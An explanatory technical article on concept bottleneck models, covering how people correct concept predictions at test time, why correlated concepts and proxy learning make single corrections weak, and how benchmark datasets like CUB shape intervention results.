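# Correlated concepts and test-time corrections in concept bottleneck models

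## Concept bottleneck models and how a person corrects them

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a neural network that makes a prediction in two steps. It first estimates human-readable attributes of the input, called concepts, and then predicts a label from those estimates alone. Given a photograph of a bird, it might estimate "yellow belly" and "black wings" and use these to predict the species. Given a knee x-ray, it might estimate bone spurs and joint-space narrowing and use these to predict the severity of arthritis. Researchers built models of this kind for faces and animals as early as 2009, but end-to-end networks, which go straight from pixels to label, soon overtook them. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived the idea with modern networks and found that their models were no less accurate than end-to-end networks on knee x-rays but a few percentage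 points less accurate on birds.

Concept bottleneck models are appealing because a person can intervene between the two steps. Someone who can't identify a warbler can still see that it is yellow. If the model has missed this, they can enter the correct value and rerun the second step, which may change the label. This correction, called a concept intervention in the literature, happens at test time and requires no retraining. In the standard model, correcting one concept leaves the others unchanged. This matters because attributes are often correlated. For example, a bird with a yellow belly is often yellow elsewhere too.

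### From pixels to species

The concept encoder g maps the image x to a list of concept estimates, ĉ = g(x), and the label head f maps that list to a label, ŷ = f(ĉ). The head receives no other input, which is why the model is called a "bottleneck" model.

Koh and colleagues built their encoder for birds from Inception-v3, a standard image-recognition network, with one output for each of 112 concepts. Each output is a logit ℓ, a real number that the sigmoid function σ(ℓ) = 1/(1 + e^−ℓ) turns into a probability. The label head is a single linear layer. For each species, it multiplies every concept value by a learned weight and adds up the results, then predicts the species with the highest total. Suppose a photograph shows a yellow warbler, a bird with an entirely yellow body, in shadow, and the concept "primary colour: yellow" gets a logit of −0.85, or a probability of about 0.30. Yellow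 warbler has a large positive weight on this concept, so the low value reduces its total enough that the model predicts a duller species.

Training requires images with both concept labels and a species label, but at test time the model needs only the image. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training. In independent training, the encoder learns to predict concepts from images, while the head learns separately to predict species from the true concepts. At test time, the head uses the encoder's estimates instead. In sequential training, the encoder is trained first, and the head then learns from the encoder's outputs, including their errors. Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising the label loss plus λ times the sum of the concept losses. When λ is small, the encoder's outputs can stop matching the concepts and instead encode whatever helps to predict the species. The model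 becomes an ordinary network as λ goes to zero and approaches the sequential model as λ grows.

On the bird photographs, the joint model misclassified 19.9% of test images, compared with 24.0% for the independent model, 24.3% for the sequential model and 17.5% for an ordinary network. All three bottleneck models got about 3% of the individual concept values wrong.

### Making a correction

The effect of a correction depends on what the encoder passes to the head. The simplest case is hard concepts, where probabilities of 0.5 or more become 1 and lower ones become 0, so the warbler's 0.30 becomes 0. When the person changes it to 1, the head recomputes its totals, and the total for yellow warbler rises by its weight on that concept. The encoder does not run again, and the other 111 values stay the same. Some newer models do update the other values, and *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck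 Models* (2026) gives the lack of such updates as a reason users may have to correct related concepts one by one. With soft concepts passed as probabilities, the procedure is the same, but the value goes from 0.30 to 1, so the total rises by 0.70 times the weight.

Corrections are more awkward when the head takes logits, because no finite logit corresponds to a probability of exactly 1. The sequential and joint models of Koh and colleagues pass logits to the head because training works better that way. To correct a concept, Koh and colleagues collect the logits that the encoder produces for it across the training set, then set its logit to the 95th percentile if the concept is present and to the 5th percentile if it is absent. If the 95th percentile for yellow primary colour is 2.5, the correction moves the warbler's logit from −0.85 to 2.5, which raises the probability from 0.30 to 0.92.

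*Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues, 2024) points out that the percentile rule can move a logit in the wrong direction. If the encoder had already produced a logit of 3.2, a person who confirmed that the bird is yellow would lower it to 2.5. The rule is also rough for rare concepts. Koh and colleagues kept bird attributes that occur in as few as 10 of the 200 species, or about 5% of images. For an attribute that rare, the 95th percentile lies close to the border between the images that show it and the images that do not.

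A concept embedding model (CEM) replaces the single number with a vector. In the design that Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, introduced, the network computes two vectors for each concept from the image, a "present" embedding c⁺ and an "absent" embedding c⁻. A small scoring function, shared by all concepts, turns the pair into a probability p̂, and the head receives the mixture

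ĉ = p̂ c⁺ + (1 − p̂) c⁻.

To correct a concept, the person sets its predicted probability p̂ to 1 if the concept is present or 0 if it is absent. No percentile is needed, because p̂ can take exactly those values. If the model predicted 0.1 for a concept that is present, the correction changes the mixture from 0.1 c⁺ + 0.9 c⁻ to c⁺. But c⁺ depends on the image, so the head still receives different vectors for two birds with the same corrected concept. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that, among birds with the same value for "has white wings", the vectors for that concept were close together when the birds were of the same species.

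Leakage is information about the input or the label that a concept's representation carries to the label head beyond the concept's own value. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) distinguishes inter-concept leakage from task leakage. In inter-concept leakage, the representation Ĉᵢ has more mutual information with another concept Cⱼ than the true value Cᵢ has (I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)). In task leakage, the representation has more mutual information with the label Y than the true value has (I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)).

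### Simulated corrections and the datasets behind them

Most of the evidence on corrections comes from experiments without people. The experimenter takes a test image, looks up the true value of a concept in the dataset's annotations, and enters it into the model as if an expert had supplied it. This simulates an expert who never makes mistakes. Whether that is a fair substitute for a real expert depends on where the annotations come from, and most of them come from four datasets.

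| Dataset | Images | Classes | Concepts | Source of the "true" concept values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds) | 11,788 | 200 species | 112, in 28 groups | Crowdworkers, then a majority vote within each species |
| AwA2 (Animals with Attributes 2) | 37,322 | 50 animals | 85 | Attributes supplied with the dataset |
| CelebA (celebrity faces) | over 200,000 | 256 | 8, or 6 in some experiments | Attributes supplied with the dataset, some of them noisy |
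| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 60,000 | 10 | 143 | Automatic labels from CLIP |

CUB is the main dataset in this literature, and the way its concepts are labelled affects almost every result. The original annotations are noisy because a single crowdworker supplied each one, and workers differ on, for example, whether a belly is red or rufous. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows have black wings, all crows are labelled as having black wings. Later work mostly did the same. The "true" concepts on CUB are thus identical for every photograph of a species, and a simulated correction reveals the species' label even when the bird in the picture doesn't match it. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the black tern. Most photographs show black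 underparts and some show white ones, but the simulated expert answers "black" for all of them. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that their results on CUB are optimistic for this reason. When a body part is hidden, the usual convention sets its concepts to 0, and Shin and colleagues found that this alone can make predictions worse.

Each of the 28 groups contains the concepts that describe one property, such as the patterns a back can have. Koh and colleagues reasoned that a person asked about the wing would name its colour, so one query gives the values of all the concepts in the group.

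Experimenters create artificial classes for CelebA by picking the eight most balanced attributes and treating each of the 2⁸ = 256 combinations as a class. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues gave their models only six concepts. Six binary concepts can separate at most 64 classes, so even perfect corrections don't fully determine the label. Singhi, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe a version with eight concepts, yet their standard model stays below 38% accuracy with every concept corrected. They attribute this to insufficient concept information, which is puzzling if the same eight attributes define the classes.

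For CIFAR-10, Vandenhirtz and colleagues used 143 concepts that earlier researchers had generated with the language model GPT-3. They labelled the images for these concepts with CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. A concept counts as present if the image matches its description better than the negation of that description. A correction on CIFAR-10 therefore replaces the encoder's estimate with CLIP's, without any human judgement.

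### Reading an intervention curve

Researchers usually report such experiments with an intervention curve, which plots accuracy against the number of concepts corrected per image. (Some plot error instead, so a good curve falls.) The curve starts at the model's accuracy with no corrections and ends at its accuracy with every concept set to its true value. The end point depends on the label head and on how much the concepts reveal about the label, and hardly at all on the encoder. The slope shows how much each correction improves accuracy. For the sequential model of Singhi and colleagues on CUB, the curve starts at about 68%, reaches 90% after 13 corrections and flattens out near 94% after about 24.

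The horizontal axis counts all concepts supplied, whether or not the model had them wrong. Koh and colleagues report a concept error of 3.4% for their independent and sequential models, or about four wrong values among the 112 for an average bird. Most simulated corrections on CUB therefore confirm values the model already had right, and at most push a probability closer to 0 or 1. The order of the corrections also matters a great deal, since most of the effort in a random order goes to confirmations.

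Researchers do not agree on the unit. Koh and colleagues, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, and Singhi and colleagues count *groups* on CUB, so their axis ends at 28. Vandenhirtz and colleagues count single concepts, and theirs runs to 112. Curves from the two camps cannot be laid over each other, and rescaling the axis does not help. Shin and colleagues measured both on CUB, asking how much correction it takes to halve the error:

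| Order of correction | Single concepts | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 43 of 112 | 11 of 28 |
| Most uncertain first | 12 of 112 | 7 of 28 |

A group in CUB holds four concepts on average. When corrections are made in random order, the number of concepts corrected is about four times the number of groups corrected. When the most uncertain concepts come first, the factor drops below two. A claim that a model needs "ten corrections" on CUB therefore means little unless the reader knows whether these are corrections to concepts or to groups.

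### Which models respond best

Koh and colleagues found that independently trained models respond best to corrections. They tested this on CUB and on 36,369 knee x-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, where the model predicts a severity grade from 0 to 3 using ten graded clinical concepts. On the x-rays, supplying the correct values of just two concepts cut the typical error in the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Without corrections, the independent model had a slightly higher error than the sequential and joint models (0.435 against 0.418), but it had the lowest error when all ten concepts were replaced. It also gained more from corrections than the other two models on CUB.

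They attribute this to a mismatch between training and use. The head of an independent model is trained on true concepts, which are also what corrections supply. A sequential or joint head is trained on the encoder's estimates, which have a different distribution, so each correction moves the head's input further from its training data. On CUB, they suspected that the percentile rule also contributed, so they trained a joint model whose head receives probabilities instead of logits. Its error before correction was higher (22.4% against 19.9%), but it responded better to corrections.

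Later results are mostly consistent with this. Shin and colleagues also found independent training generally the most effective, and offered the same explanation. Singhi and colleagues made a cleaner comparison, because their sequential and independent models share one encoder and differ only in the head. On CUB, the area under the accuracy curve was about 8% larger for the independent model. On AwA2, where accuracy was already near its ceiling, it was less than 1% larger, and on CelebA there was practically no difference.

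The mismatch cannot be the only factor in how well corrections work. When Koh and colleagues replaced the three-layer head of their x-ray models with a linear one, accuracy before correction barely changed, but corrections became less effective. This happened even with the independent model, whose head had been trained on true concepts. They had no explanation for the drop in effectiveness.

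## What it means for concepts to be correlated

"Correlated" can mean two things, which papers on concept bottleneck models often don't distinguish. If a person corrects "yellow belly", it seems natural for the model to revise "yellow breast" too, because the two usually occur together, but whether that revision is justified depends on which meaning applies.

Dataset correlation is how often two concepts occur together across a dataset. The usual measure is the Pearson coefficient, which for binary concepts is 1 if they always agree, −1 if they always differ and 0 if they are unrelated. Within-image dependence is how much knowing one concept changes the probability of another when the image is already known. Two concepts can be independent in this sense in every image even if they are almost perfectly correlated across the dataset. Neither dataset correlation nor within-image dependence implies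 that one concept causes the other.

*On Label Dependence and Loss Minimization in Multi-Label Classification* (2012) makes the same distinction between marginal and conditional dependence for models that assign several yes-or-no labels to one input. It argues that the benefit of using either kind of dependence depends partly on the loss that the model minimises. The usual loss for a concept encoder is a sum with one term per concept, and the encoder minimises it by getting each concept's own probability right. That loss does not require the encoder to represent how uncertainty about one concept is related to uncertainty about another.

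### Splitting the covariance

The law of total covariance shows how the two notions fit together. For two binary concepts cᵢ and cⱼ and an image x,

Cov(cᵢ, cⱼ) = E[Cov(cᵢ, cⱼ | x)] + Cov(E[cᵢ | x], E[cⱼ | x]).

The left side is the covariance across the dataset. Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives the dataset correlation.

E[Cov(cᵢ, cⱼ | x)] is the within-image covariance, averaged over all images. For one image, the covariance is P(cᵢ = 1, cⱼ = 1 | x) − pᵢpⱼ, where pᵢ = E[cᵢ | x] is the probability that concept i is present in that image. It is positive if the two concepts are more likely to occur together in that image than they would be if they were independent.

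The between-image covariance, Cov(E[cᵢ | x], E[cⱼ | x]), measures whether the probabilities of the two concepts rise and fall together across images. It is large if the images that make a yellow belly likely also make a yellow breast likely.

Only the within-image covariance lets a correction to one concept add anything new about another. If a person reports that concept i is present, the probability of concept j should become

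P(cⱼ = 1 | cᵢ = 1, x) = pⱼ + Cov(cᵢ, cⱼ | x) / pᵢ.

If the person reports that concept cᵢ is absent, the probability of cⱼ should become pⱼ − Cov(cᵢ, cⱼ | x) / (1 − pᵢ). When the within-image covariance is zero, reporting cᵢ as present or absent does not change the probability of cⱼ, however high the correlation across the dataset. The between-image covariance does not appear in these formulas because the probabilities are already conditioned on the image.

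Two imaginary datasets illustrate how between-image covariance differs from within-image covariance. In both, half the birds have a yellow belly and a yellow breast and the other half have neither, so the two concepts have a covariance of 0.25 and a correlation of 1. In the first dataset, every photograph is sharp, so the probabilities of the two concepts given the photograph are either both 1 or both 0. All of the covariance is between images, and correcting the belly concept provides no new information about the breast. In the second dataset, every photograph is so dark that both concepts have a probability of 0.5. All of the covariance is within images, and learning that the belly is yellow raises the probability of a yellow breast from 0.5 to 1.

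A standard concept bottleneck model outputs a separate probability for each concept but no within-image covariance. Some newer models add one, for example by placing a Gaussian distribution over the concepts.

### Sharp photographs, blurred photographs and exclusive concepts

Real photographs are rarely as simple as these. In a fairly sharp one, both concepts might have a probability of 0.99. The within-image covariance is then at most 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01, and confirming that the belly is yellow raises the breast's probability from 0.99 to at most 1. A report that the belly is *not* yellow could lower it to 0, but if the probabilities are accurate, a person would report this for only one such photograph in a hundred.

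This happens more often if the encoder is overconfident. The label head receives only the encoder's outputs ĉ, not the image, so the covariance that matters in practice is Cov(cᵢ, cⱼ | ĉ). The law holds equally well with ĉ in place of x. Someone looking at the photograph may have no doubt about the belly or the breast, but the encoder may still have got both wrong for the same reason, and then a correction to one is good evidence about the other.

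In a blurred photograph, the species is often uncertain. Suppose the image could show either a yellow warbler, with probability 0.3, or a dull species with neither a yellow belly nor a yellow breast, with probability 0.7. Each concept then has a probability of 0.3, and their covariance within the image is 0.3 − 0.09 = 0.21. Correcting the belly concept to "yellow" raises the probability of a yellow breast from 0.3 to 1. Concepts can be correlated in this way within an image even if they are uncorrelated across all 200 species in the dataset. For example, if one candidate has a yellow belly and a black crown and the other has neither, knowing whether the belly is yellow also tells us whether the crown is black. A table of dataset correlations would not show this dependence.

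Mutually exclusive concepts, such as "small" and "medium" for a bird's size, never occur together, so their covariance within an image is −pᵢpⱼ, where pᵢ and pⱼ are their probabilities given that image. Suppose half the photographs show obviously large birds, and the other half show birds that could equally well be small or medium. The covariance is −0.25 in each ambiguous photograph, which averages −0.125 over the dataset. But the two probabilities also vary together across images, since both are 0 for the large birds and 0.5 for the rest, and this adds 0.0625. The total covariance is −0.0625, which gives a correlation of only −0.33, even though knowing one concept determines the other in every ambiguous photograph. In experiments that correct whole groups of concepts at once, the simulated expert supplies both answers, so neither has to be inferred from the other.

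CUB is an extreme case of the blurred photograph example. Most researchers give every photograph of a species the same concept values, so the species determines all 112 concepts. Once the species is certain, the concepts have no variance, so every within-image covariance is zero. Any within-image dependence between concepts therefore comes from uncertainty about the species, and learning one concept helps predict another only by making some species more or less likely.

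The original annotations of individual photographs often differ from the species-level labels. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) compared the two for 17 concepts. When the species-level label marked a concept as present, the photograph's annotation agreed only 57.5% of the time. Some of the disagreement is noise from the crowdworkers, and some is presumably real variation within a species. With labels for individual images, two concepts could remain dependent even when the species is known, but the standard CUB experiments cannot show this because they use species-level labels.

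### One concept as a proxy for another

Between-image covariance doesn't help with corrections, but it can cause serious problems in training. If two concepts nearly always agree in the training images, an encoder can score well on both by detecting only one and using it as a proxy for the other.

In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023) looked for proxies in encoders trained on CUB and on GTSRB, a set of 50,000 photographs of 43 kinds of German traffic sign. GTSRB has no concept labels, so they defined 43 concepts covering colours, shapes, numbers and symbols. The most correlated pairs on CUB describe the same colour on neighbouring or overlapping parts, such as a blue forehead and a blue crown, or yellow underparts and a yellow belly. The most negatively correlated pairs include contradictory ones, such as small and medium size.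 On GTSRB, the octagonal shape is correlated with the word "stop", and a white main colour is correlated with a red border.

For each pair of concepts, the encoder's accuracy on images where both are present or both are absent was compared with its accuracy on images where only one is present. An encoder that uses one concept as a proxy for the other would be right when the two agree and wrong when they differ. On CUB, the encoder was less accurate on images where strongly correlated concepts differ, and the pattern reversed for strongly negative correlations. Only 119 of the 5,095 pairs compared had a correlation above 0.6, while 4,011 had one between −0.2 and 0.2. On GTSRB, only 18 of 903 pairs had enough images for the comparison. The trend looked similar, but the confidence intervals were wide.

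Heidemann and colleagues also edited a few photographs to remove a concept. When they erased a bird's bill, the encoder still predicted three attributes of the bill with high confidence, two of them even when the whole head was erased. On traffic signs, they tested the digits 1 and 2, whose correlation is 0.64. Erasing the 1 barely changed either prediction, while erasing the 2 changed both, as if the 2 were a proxy for the 1. The accuracy comparison had suggested the reverse, since the encoder did worse on the 2 when only one of the digits was present, and about equally well on the 1. Heidemann and colleagues suggest that other correlated features, which pairwise correlations do not capture, were also involved.

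Because real datasets contain many overlapping correlations, Heidemann and colleagues built their own with CLEVR, a program that renders scenes of simple 3D objects. Each scene held two to four shapes, and the concepts were the presence of a cube, sphere, cylinder, cone, torus (a ring) or icosphere (a faceted ball). They varied the correlation between torus and icosphere in the training images, then tested the encoders on images where the two were uncorrelated. Accuracy on the torus stayed high throughout, but accuracy on the icosphere dropped at correlations of about 0.9 and above, or at lower correlations when there was less training data.

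The effect of using less data suggests that the absolute number of images in which the concepts differ matters, and Heidemann and colleagues also interpret it this way. If each shape appears in half the images, a correlation of 0.9 means that exactly one of the two appears in 5% of them. That is 500 informative images out of 10,000, or 100 if only a fifth of the data is available.

For a model trained at a correlation of 0.89 on half the data, accuracy looked fine on test images with the same correlation as the training images, so an ordinary test set would not have revealed its failure on the icosphere. The failure did appear in three other tests, which compared images where the two shapes agree with images where they differ, removed the icosphere from the scene, and checked whether the most influential pixel lay on it.

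They then trained an encoder for each of the 15 pairs of shapes with a correlation of exactly 1. These are some of the results, again on uncorrelated test images:

| Pair with correlation 1 | Accuracy on the first shape | Accuracy on the second shape | Other shapes below 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torus and icosphere | 99.5% | 43.1% | Sphere, 82.3% |
| Cube and cone | 45.1% | 99.8% | Cylinder, 80.7% |
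| Cylinder and torus | 46.9% | 99.3% | Cube, 74.6% |
| Cube and sphere | 66.1% | 78.4% | None |
| Cone and torus | 67.2% | 77.5% | None |

In the first three rows, the encoder learned one shape and used it for both, and the low scores match what this substitution would produce. If the test images contain two, three or four different shapes equally often, chosen at random, any two given shapes are both present or both absent in about 44% of images. An encoder that answered "icosphere" whenever it detected a torus would be right about 44% of the time. For cube and sphere, and for cone and torus, the encoder partially learned each shape. Scores usually stayed high for distinctive shapes such as the torus and the cone, presumably because they are easier to learn.

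The encoder also did worse on shapes outside the pair. When it failed to learn the cube, it often got worse at the cylinder, perhaps because the two look alike and would normally share features.

### Two remedies in training

One of two remedies Heidemann and colleagues tried was to train a separate network for each concept. This largely removed the side effects. For example, with cube and cone perfectly correlated, accuracy on the cylinder rose by 18 points. But it helped little with the correlated shapes themselves. Bader and colleagues later trained separate networks on real bird concepts and tested them on pictures of birds with one attribute changed. The networks detected the new attribute in 0.39% of cases and never predicted the old one, so they seem to have predicted "absent" for nearly everything.

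The other remedy gives more weight in the loss to images that contain only one of the two correlated shapes. At a correlation of 0.94 between torus and icosphere, a weight of 14 raised accuracy on the icosphere from 71.9% to 80.6%. At the same correlation between cube and cone, a weight of 18 raised accuracy on the cube from 75.6% to 83.2%. At correlations just below 0.9, where accuracy already exceeded 90%, the gain was three to four percentage points.

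Neither result reached the accuracy of a model trained on uncorrelated data. At a correlation of 0.94, balanced concepts differ in 3% of images. By a rough calculation, a weight of 14 makes those images count for about 30% of the total, the same share as at a correlation of about 0.4. In the earlier results, a correlation of 0.4 was harmless when there was plenty of data, so the remaining problem is probably the small number of distinct images in which the concepts differ, which weighting cannot increase. At a correlation of 1, weighting cannot help because the concepts never differ.

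The remedy is also untested on datasets like CUB, where it would matter most. Heidemann and colleagues applied it to datasets with one correlated pair and a separate network for each concept. CUB has over a hundred pairs with correlations above 0.6, and a weight that helps one pair may distort another. CUB also labels concepts by species, so two concepts differ on either all of a species' images or none of them. If they differ on just three of the 200 species, weighting mostly means showing the encoder those three more often.

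### Which part of the image the encoder uses

If a model uses a proxy for "yellow belly", its prediction should depend on some other part of the bird. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* by blacking out parts of the image. On CUB, covering a concept's own body part changed the concept's predicted value by 0.113 on average, and covering an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. With a bird's tail covered, the model still predicted the tail's colour. The gap was wider on COCO (0.144 against 0.095), where the images show everyday scenes and the concepts are objects.

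For comparison, Raman and colleagues made synthetic images in which the shape at one position is independent of the shape at every other. On these images, a standard model relied much more on the correct region. Covering the relevant shape changed the prediction by 0.500, while covering another shape changed it by 0.052. This is consistent with correlation causing the problem on CUB, but correlation cannot be the whole explanation. On the same synthetic images, they could flip the model's concept predictions almost completely by searching for the worst possible changes *outside* the concept's own region. The altered images look nothing like normal inputs, but they show that an encoder can depend on the wrong pixels even when those pixels carry no information about the concept.

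Raman and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect proxies. Suppose s different concept values each predict the target concept with an error of at most α, and each occurs with a probability of at least β. They state that a predictor that uses only those other concepts can then achieve an error of at most

α + (1 − β)ˢ.

With α = 0.05, β = 0.3 and s = 10, the error bound is just under 8% for an encoder that uses no pixels of the concept itself. The (1 − β)ˢ term assumes that the s values occur independently, which is unlikely for strongly correlated concepts, so the error of real proxies may exceed the bound. Low test error still does not prove that an encoder detects the concept.

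Showing the model a bird with an unusual combination of parts is a more direct test than covering part of a photograph, which produces an odd image and may leave some of the covered part visible. Bader and colleagues used an image generator to make 38,400 pictures of 33 CUB species with one attribute replaced, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. People recognised the new attribute 94.0% of the time, compared with 40.8% for a standard independently trained model. The model still reported the old attribute in about half the pictures, although its concept accuracy on ordinary CUB photographs was above 95%. For the blue jay with the yellow crown, a concept bottleneck model predicted exactly the concepts of a normal blue jay.

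Bader and colleagues stress that every model detected the new attribute less often than a coin toss would. That comparison is a little harsh, because a model that leans towards "absent" will miss new attributes but correctly drop old ones. The concept embedding model found 45.7% of the new attributes and dropped 87.2% of the old ones, and the average of the two is well above chance. Species-level labels don't fully explain the missed attributes, since standard models trained on the annotations of individual photographs found the new attribute even less often (32.8% for the independent model).

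Ngo, Nguyen Duc and colleagues (2026), in *What You See Is What You Certify*, ran a similar test on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds assembled from five interchangeable parts. They held out 10 of the 50 combinations, but every part still appeared in training. On familiar combinations, a jointly trained model identified each part correctly 94–99% of the time. On new combinations, its accuracy fell to 81% for wings, 77% for eyes, 72% for beaks and 26% for tails. Of its errors, 75% matched the value that usually accompanies one of the bird's other parts, compared with 60% expected by chance.

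The evidence from photographs of traffic signs is more striking. When the model misidentified the pictogram on an unfamiliar sign, 84% of its wrong predictions were pictograms that had appeared with the same frame in training. Based on how common the pictograms are, 18% would be expected.

Ngo and colleagues largely solved the problem on FunnyBirds by giving the network a crop around each part instead of the whole image, which raised accuracy on new combinations to at least 98% for every part. However, the cropped model correctly classified only 60.5% of images of familiar birds, compared with 69.6% for the joint model. On traffic signs, cropping reduced the copying to 32%, still above the expected 13%. Crops also cannot separate concepts that describe the same region, such as the colour and pattern of a belly.

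Encoders also depend on the image background. Huang, Lai and Yue (2026), in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, masked the background of CUB photographs and found that a standard model's concept accuracy fell from 90.8% to 85.3%, while its species accuracy fell from 65.3% to 36.0%. In another example, they masked the relevant parts of a hummingbird, and several of the concept logits rose while the model still named the right species. These results come from single training runs.

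### Whether models capture the relations between concepts

Models that rely heavily on correlations between concepts do not always represent them well, as Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2024) found in *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models*. They trained a concept embedding model on handwritten digits in which each digit always has its own colour, averaged each concept's embedding over the training images that contain it, and looked for its nearest neighbour. The nearest neighbour of "2", for example, should be the colour of the 2s. The model got the nearest neighbour wrong for 13% of concepts, with large differences between runs. On CUB, the relations it learned also changed considerably from one random seed to another.

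The test compares the embeddings with a table of how often concepts occur together, so it measures whether they reflect correlation across the dataset. Passing it is neither necessary nor sufficient for an embedding to be useful for within-image dependence. The result also does not contradict the evidence for proxies, because an encoder can use the same patch of yellow for two concepts and still represent them with very different vectors.

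Proxies may explain why corrections fail, but this is an inference. Heidemann and colleagues trained only concept encoders, with no label head, so they did not measure how correcting a concept affects the label. The inference is plausible. If an encoder predicts the colour of the belly, the breast and the underparts from the same patch, a shadow on that patch can make all three wrong at once, and a person who corrects only the belly leaves the other two wrong. Whether the label also stays wrong depends on how much weight the label head gives to each concept.

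## Why correcting one concept often leaves the prediction wrong

Correcting one wrong concept often leaves the label wrong. On CUB, Singhi and colleagues had to supply about 13 corrections per image to raise a sequential model's accuracy from about 68% to 90%. Each correction covered a whole group of concepts, so this was nearly half of the 28 groups, even though they first corrected the concepts the model was least sure of. Participants in the user studies in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) made only two or three corrections on average.

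The figure of 13 does not mean that a misclassified bird needs 13 corrections, because it also counts confirmations and images that the model already classified correctly. It still shows that most of the improvement comes slowly. The usual explanation combines three claims:

1. The encoder tends to get correlated concepts wrong together.
2. A label head trained on redundant concepts spreads its weight over them.
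3. A standard concept bottleneck model leaves the other concepts unchanged after a correction.

If all three are true, one correction supplies only part of the evidence for the right label, and the uncorrected neighbours still lower its score. Singhi and colleagues attribute much of the weak response to these unchanged neighbours, and *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) gives the same explanation for existing models. But unchanged neighbours only hurt the prediction if they are wrong and the head gives them weight.

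### How the head divides its weight

Suppose k concepts, such as yellow belly, yellow breast, yellow underparts and yellow primary colour, always have the same value in the training data. A linear head's predictions in training then depend only on the sum of the concepts' weights, w. The training loss is the same whether all of w is on the belly or it is divided in any other way.

Something else has to settle the division. Often it is weight decay, a penalty on the sum of squared weights, which favours the solution with the smallest norm. To find that solution, write each weight as wᵢ = w/k + dᵢ, where the deviations dᵢ add up to zero. Then

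Σ wᵢ² = w²/k + Σ dᵢ².

The sum is smallest when every deviation is zero, so each concept gets a weight of w/k. Even without a penalty, gradient descent tends to give a similar result if the weights start near zero, because the weights of concepts with identical values receive identical updates.

Splitting a total weight w equally among k concepts reduces noise in the weighted sum before any correction. If each concept has independent noise with variance σ², the noise in the sum has variance w²σ²/k, compared with w²σ² if one concept has all the weight. But when the weight is split, correcting one concept from 0 to 1 raises the sum by only w/k.

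For example, let w = 8 and k = 4, so that each concept has a weight of 2. Suppose the model predicts "yellow warbler" if the total exceeds 5. The bird is a yellow warbler, so all four concepts should be 1. The table shows the score, which is the total minus 5. A positive score means the model predicts the right label.

| Concepts wrongly set to 0 | No corrections | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
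| One | +1 | +3 | – | – |
| Two | −1 | +1 | +3 | – |
| Three | −3 | −1 | +1 | +3 |
| All four | −5 | −3 | −1 | +1 |

Spreading the weight across four concepts causes a problem only when they are wrong together. If all four are wrong, the label stays wrong until the third correction, but if only one is wrong, the other three are enough to make the label right without any correction.

One correction can fix the prediction even when the model gets all four concepts wrong together. If the belly concept had the whole weight of 8, correcting it would raise the score from −5 to +3. The score would also reach +3 if the weights stayed equal but the model revised the other three concepts after the first correction.

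With soft concepts, the number of corrections needed also depends on how confident the encoder is. If it gives each of the four concepts a probability of 0.3, the score starts at −2.6. One correction raises it to −1.2 and a second to +0.2, so two are enough. A real head for CUB compares 200 species, but the same arithmetic applies to any two of them if each weight is the difference between the two species' weights for that concept.

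### Whether the errors coincide

Average concept accuracy doesn't show whether errors fall on the same images. Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2020), in *Now You See Me (CME)*, give the example of two concepts that a model predicts with 90% accuracy each. If the errors fall on different images, 20% of images have one wrong concept. If they fall on the same images, 10% have both concepts wrong. Kazhdan and colleagues therefore measured the share of images with at least m wrong concepts.

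A concept predictor extracted from an ordinary network got at least four of the 112 concepts wrong on 25% of CUB test images. The paper reporting this result presents it as a sign that errors are common, but the result also suggests that errors cluster. The extracted predictor was less accurate than the sequential encoder of Koh and colleagues, which gets about 3.8 concepts wrong per image. If errors were independent at that rate, about 53% of images would have four or more. Since only 25% do, those images must average more than six errors each.

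This kind of clustering does not prove that the wrong concepts are correlated. A blurred photograph can cause unrelated errors, and because CUB labels concepts by species, several are marked wrong at once when a bird is unusual for its species. Other evidence suggests that correlated concepts are likely to be wrong together. Encoders often use one concept as a proxy for another, and *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) observes that models easily confuse concepts that often appear together. None of this evidence directly measures how often "yellow belly" and "yellow breast" are both wrong on the same photograph.

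Before any correction, the encoder seems to have largely made use of the correlation already, since it predicts all the concepts from the same image features. Vandenhirtz and colleagues compared a standard model with hard concepts to models that explicitly represent the dependence between concepts. On CUB, concept accuracy was 94.97% for the standard model, 95.22% for their own model and 95.33% for one that predicts concepts one after another, each from the previous ones. On CIFAR-10, it was 85.51% for the standard model and 86.00% for their own.

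The difference appeared once corrections began, with concept accuracy rising much faster in the model of Vandenhirtz and colleagues than in the standard one. We would expect this if the encoder uses correlation to process the image but cannot use it to process a correction, which arrives after the encoder has finished.

However, updating the other concepts doesn't always help. On AwA2, *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) found that corrections worked almost equally well for all the methods compared, including those that model dependence between concepts. Accuracy on AwA2 is high before any correction, which leaves little room for the methods to differ.

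### Whether the weight is spread

CUB has redundant concepts. Kazhdan and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to the true values of all 112 concepts, and it identified the species of 96.4% of test birds. The 32 concepts with the largest weights were enough for over 96%. The other 80 therefore add almost nothing when those 32 are correct, but a head trained on all 112 can still spread weight across them. These results don't show how evenly a particular head does so.

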